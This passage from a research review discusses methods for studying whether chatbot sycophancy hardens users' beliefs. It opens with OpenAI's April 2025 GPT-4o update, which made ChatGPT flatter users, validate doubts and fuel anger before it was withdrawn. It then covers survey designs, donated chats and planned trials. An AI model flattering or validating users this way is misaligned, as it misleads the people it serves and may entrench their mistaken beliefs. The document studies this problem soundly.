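The best-known case is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, including by validating doubts and fuelling anger. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April and finished the next day. Late on 27 April, the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

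To use this event, researchers would have needed a survey that was already repeatedly asking the same people how certain they were of particular beliefs. Suppose average certainty rose from 60 to 62 among ChatGPT users over those days, and from 60 to 61 among users of other chatbots. The estimated effect of the update would be 1 point, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed equally. No such study appears to exist.

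Even with a survey in place, the effect would have been hard to detect. The most sycophantic version was fully available for only two or three days, and few people would have discussed any given belief in that time. If 10% did and their certainty rose by 0.2 SD, the average rise among all users would be 0.02 SD. Detecting that would take about 39,000 people per group without a baseline measurement. OpenAI also made other changes around the same time. According to a timeline in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), it released two new models, o3 and o4-mini, eight days before the update and launched shopping features in search on the day the withdrawal began.

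A comparison group can help rule out some of these other explanations. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) examined what happened when a petition website added an AI writing tool. The trend in petition outcomes seemed to improve after the company began testing the tool, but it also improved in countries without the tool. Someone who looked only at the countries with the tool might have credited the AI with the improvement.

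Later changes to ChatGPT lasted longer. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Two weeks is enough time to run a baseline survey. But the replacement models differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides agreeableness, and many people who had stayed with GPT-4o were attached to it. Users also may not know which model they talked to, because ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when a topic was sensitive or emotional, as OpenAI confirmed in September 2025.

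Public posts are a poor substitute for surveys. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) compared trends in Reddit posts about AI companions before and after GPT-5's release and found a jump in posts about changes to the models (*d* = 0.85). These posts show what people chose to discuss in public, but not how sure they were of their beliefs.

### Experiments on live products and donated chats

A chatbot company could get much better evidence by randomly assigning half of its new users a less agreeable default for six months and surveying both groups. Companies already run short experiments of this kind. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users, looked at their ratings, preferences and usage, and found that they seemed to like it. If OpenAI had also asked those users how certain they were of their views, and asked again later, it would have had some of the evidence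 that is now missing.

Researchers can also link surveys to real chatbot use. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI showed some users an 11-question pop-up survey and matched their answers to usage records and automated labels for their conversations. With participants' consent, an experiment on validation could use the same method to see who had discussed the surveyed belief with the chatbot.

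Offering people a new chatbot works less well than changing one they already use, because many won't try it. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment in a real health service, only 17.1% of patients with access to a chatbot used it. If the same share used a sycophantic chatbot and became 0.2 SD more certain, the average rise across the whole group would be 0.034 SD. Detecting that would take about 13,400 people per group, compared with 392 if everyone used the chatbot. After the four-week health service experiment ended, the researchers found no remaining differences between physicians whose patients had been offered the chatbot and other physicians.

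Outside researchers can ask people to donate their chats. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT users requested their own data under European privacy law, shared their conversation histories with researchers and filled out a survey. If researchers repeated the survey, they could count how often a chatbot validated a particular belief between surveys and test whether more validation was followed by a larger rise in certainty about that belief.

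But the link could run the other way, because people who are becoming more certain may describe an issue more one-sidedly and so get more agreement. People who donate their chats also differ from those who don't. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 donors tended to have used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves and had lower well-being. The researchers adjusted for this with a statistical model of who was likely to donate, but such a model can't fully correct for unmeasured differences. Donated chats may be most useful for measuring how much validation people ordinarily get, so that experiments can use realistic amounts.

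*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to study long-term chatbot use, recommends combining methods because each has limits. Controlled trials can establish causes, but they usually last only weeks, and people may behave differently when they know that someone is recording their chats. Field data captures more natural behavior, but it usually can't establish causes, and companies own most of it.

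### Studies planned or under way

No registered study found so far tests whether validation hardens beliefs over months. Thaler and Wang's study, registered in August 2026 with a planned sample of 1,000 people, compares predictions people make with a chatbot that has access to their earlier political interview, with a chatbot that doesn't, and without AI. It could show whether memory makes a chatbot's forecasts confirm what people already expect, and whether people follow those forecasts, but the registration lists no long follow-up. In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) plan to ask each person 30 multiple-choice questions and randomise whether an AI agrees with their answer and whether the AI is correct. Their study is mainly about which answers people prefer, but separating agreement from accuracy in this way would also be useful in a longer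 study.

A longer trial, in Benin, is due to end in June 2027. Eke and colleagues, in *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (2026), planned to recruit about 3,000 university students around the country's presidential election in April 2026 and give two-thirds of them free access to a chatbot on WhatsApp, with no free access for the rest. The trial covers political knowledge, attitudes and voting. It doesn't vary how much the chatbot agrees with people, so it can show the effect of access but can't isolate the effect of validation.

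The closest match to a long-run study of beliefs is still only a proposal. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* outlines a six-month experiment in which 600 to 900 people would use an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to present several perspectives, or no assigned chatbot. Surveys would measure their political positions and confidence at the start and end. With 200 to 300 people per group, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations or more if it did not adjust for baseline answers.

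Researchers could get some long-run evidence sooner by surveying participants from earlier experiments again. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with their persuasion experiments in September 2026, although they hadn't preregistered a follow-up. Rathje and colleagues already have certainty ratings from before and after the chats for almost 3,300 participants in their three political experiments. A new survey could detect only a fairly large lasting effect, and it would be less informative if participants had learned at the end of the original session what the chatbots were instructed to do. But it would need no new chats, and researchers could show a counterargument to half of the people who returned.
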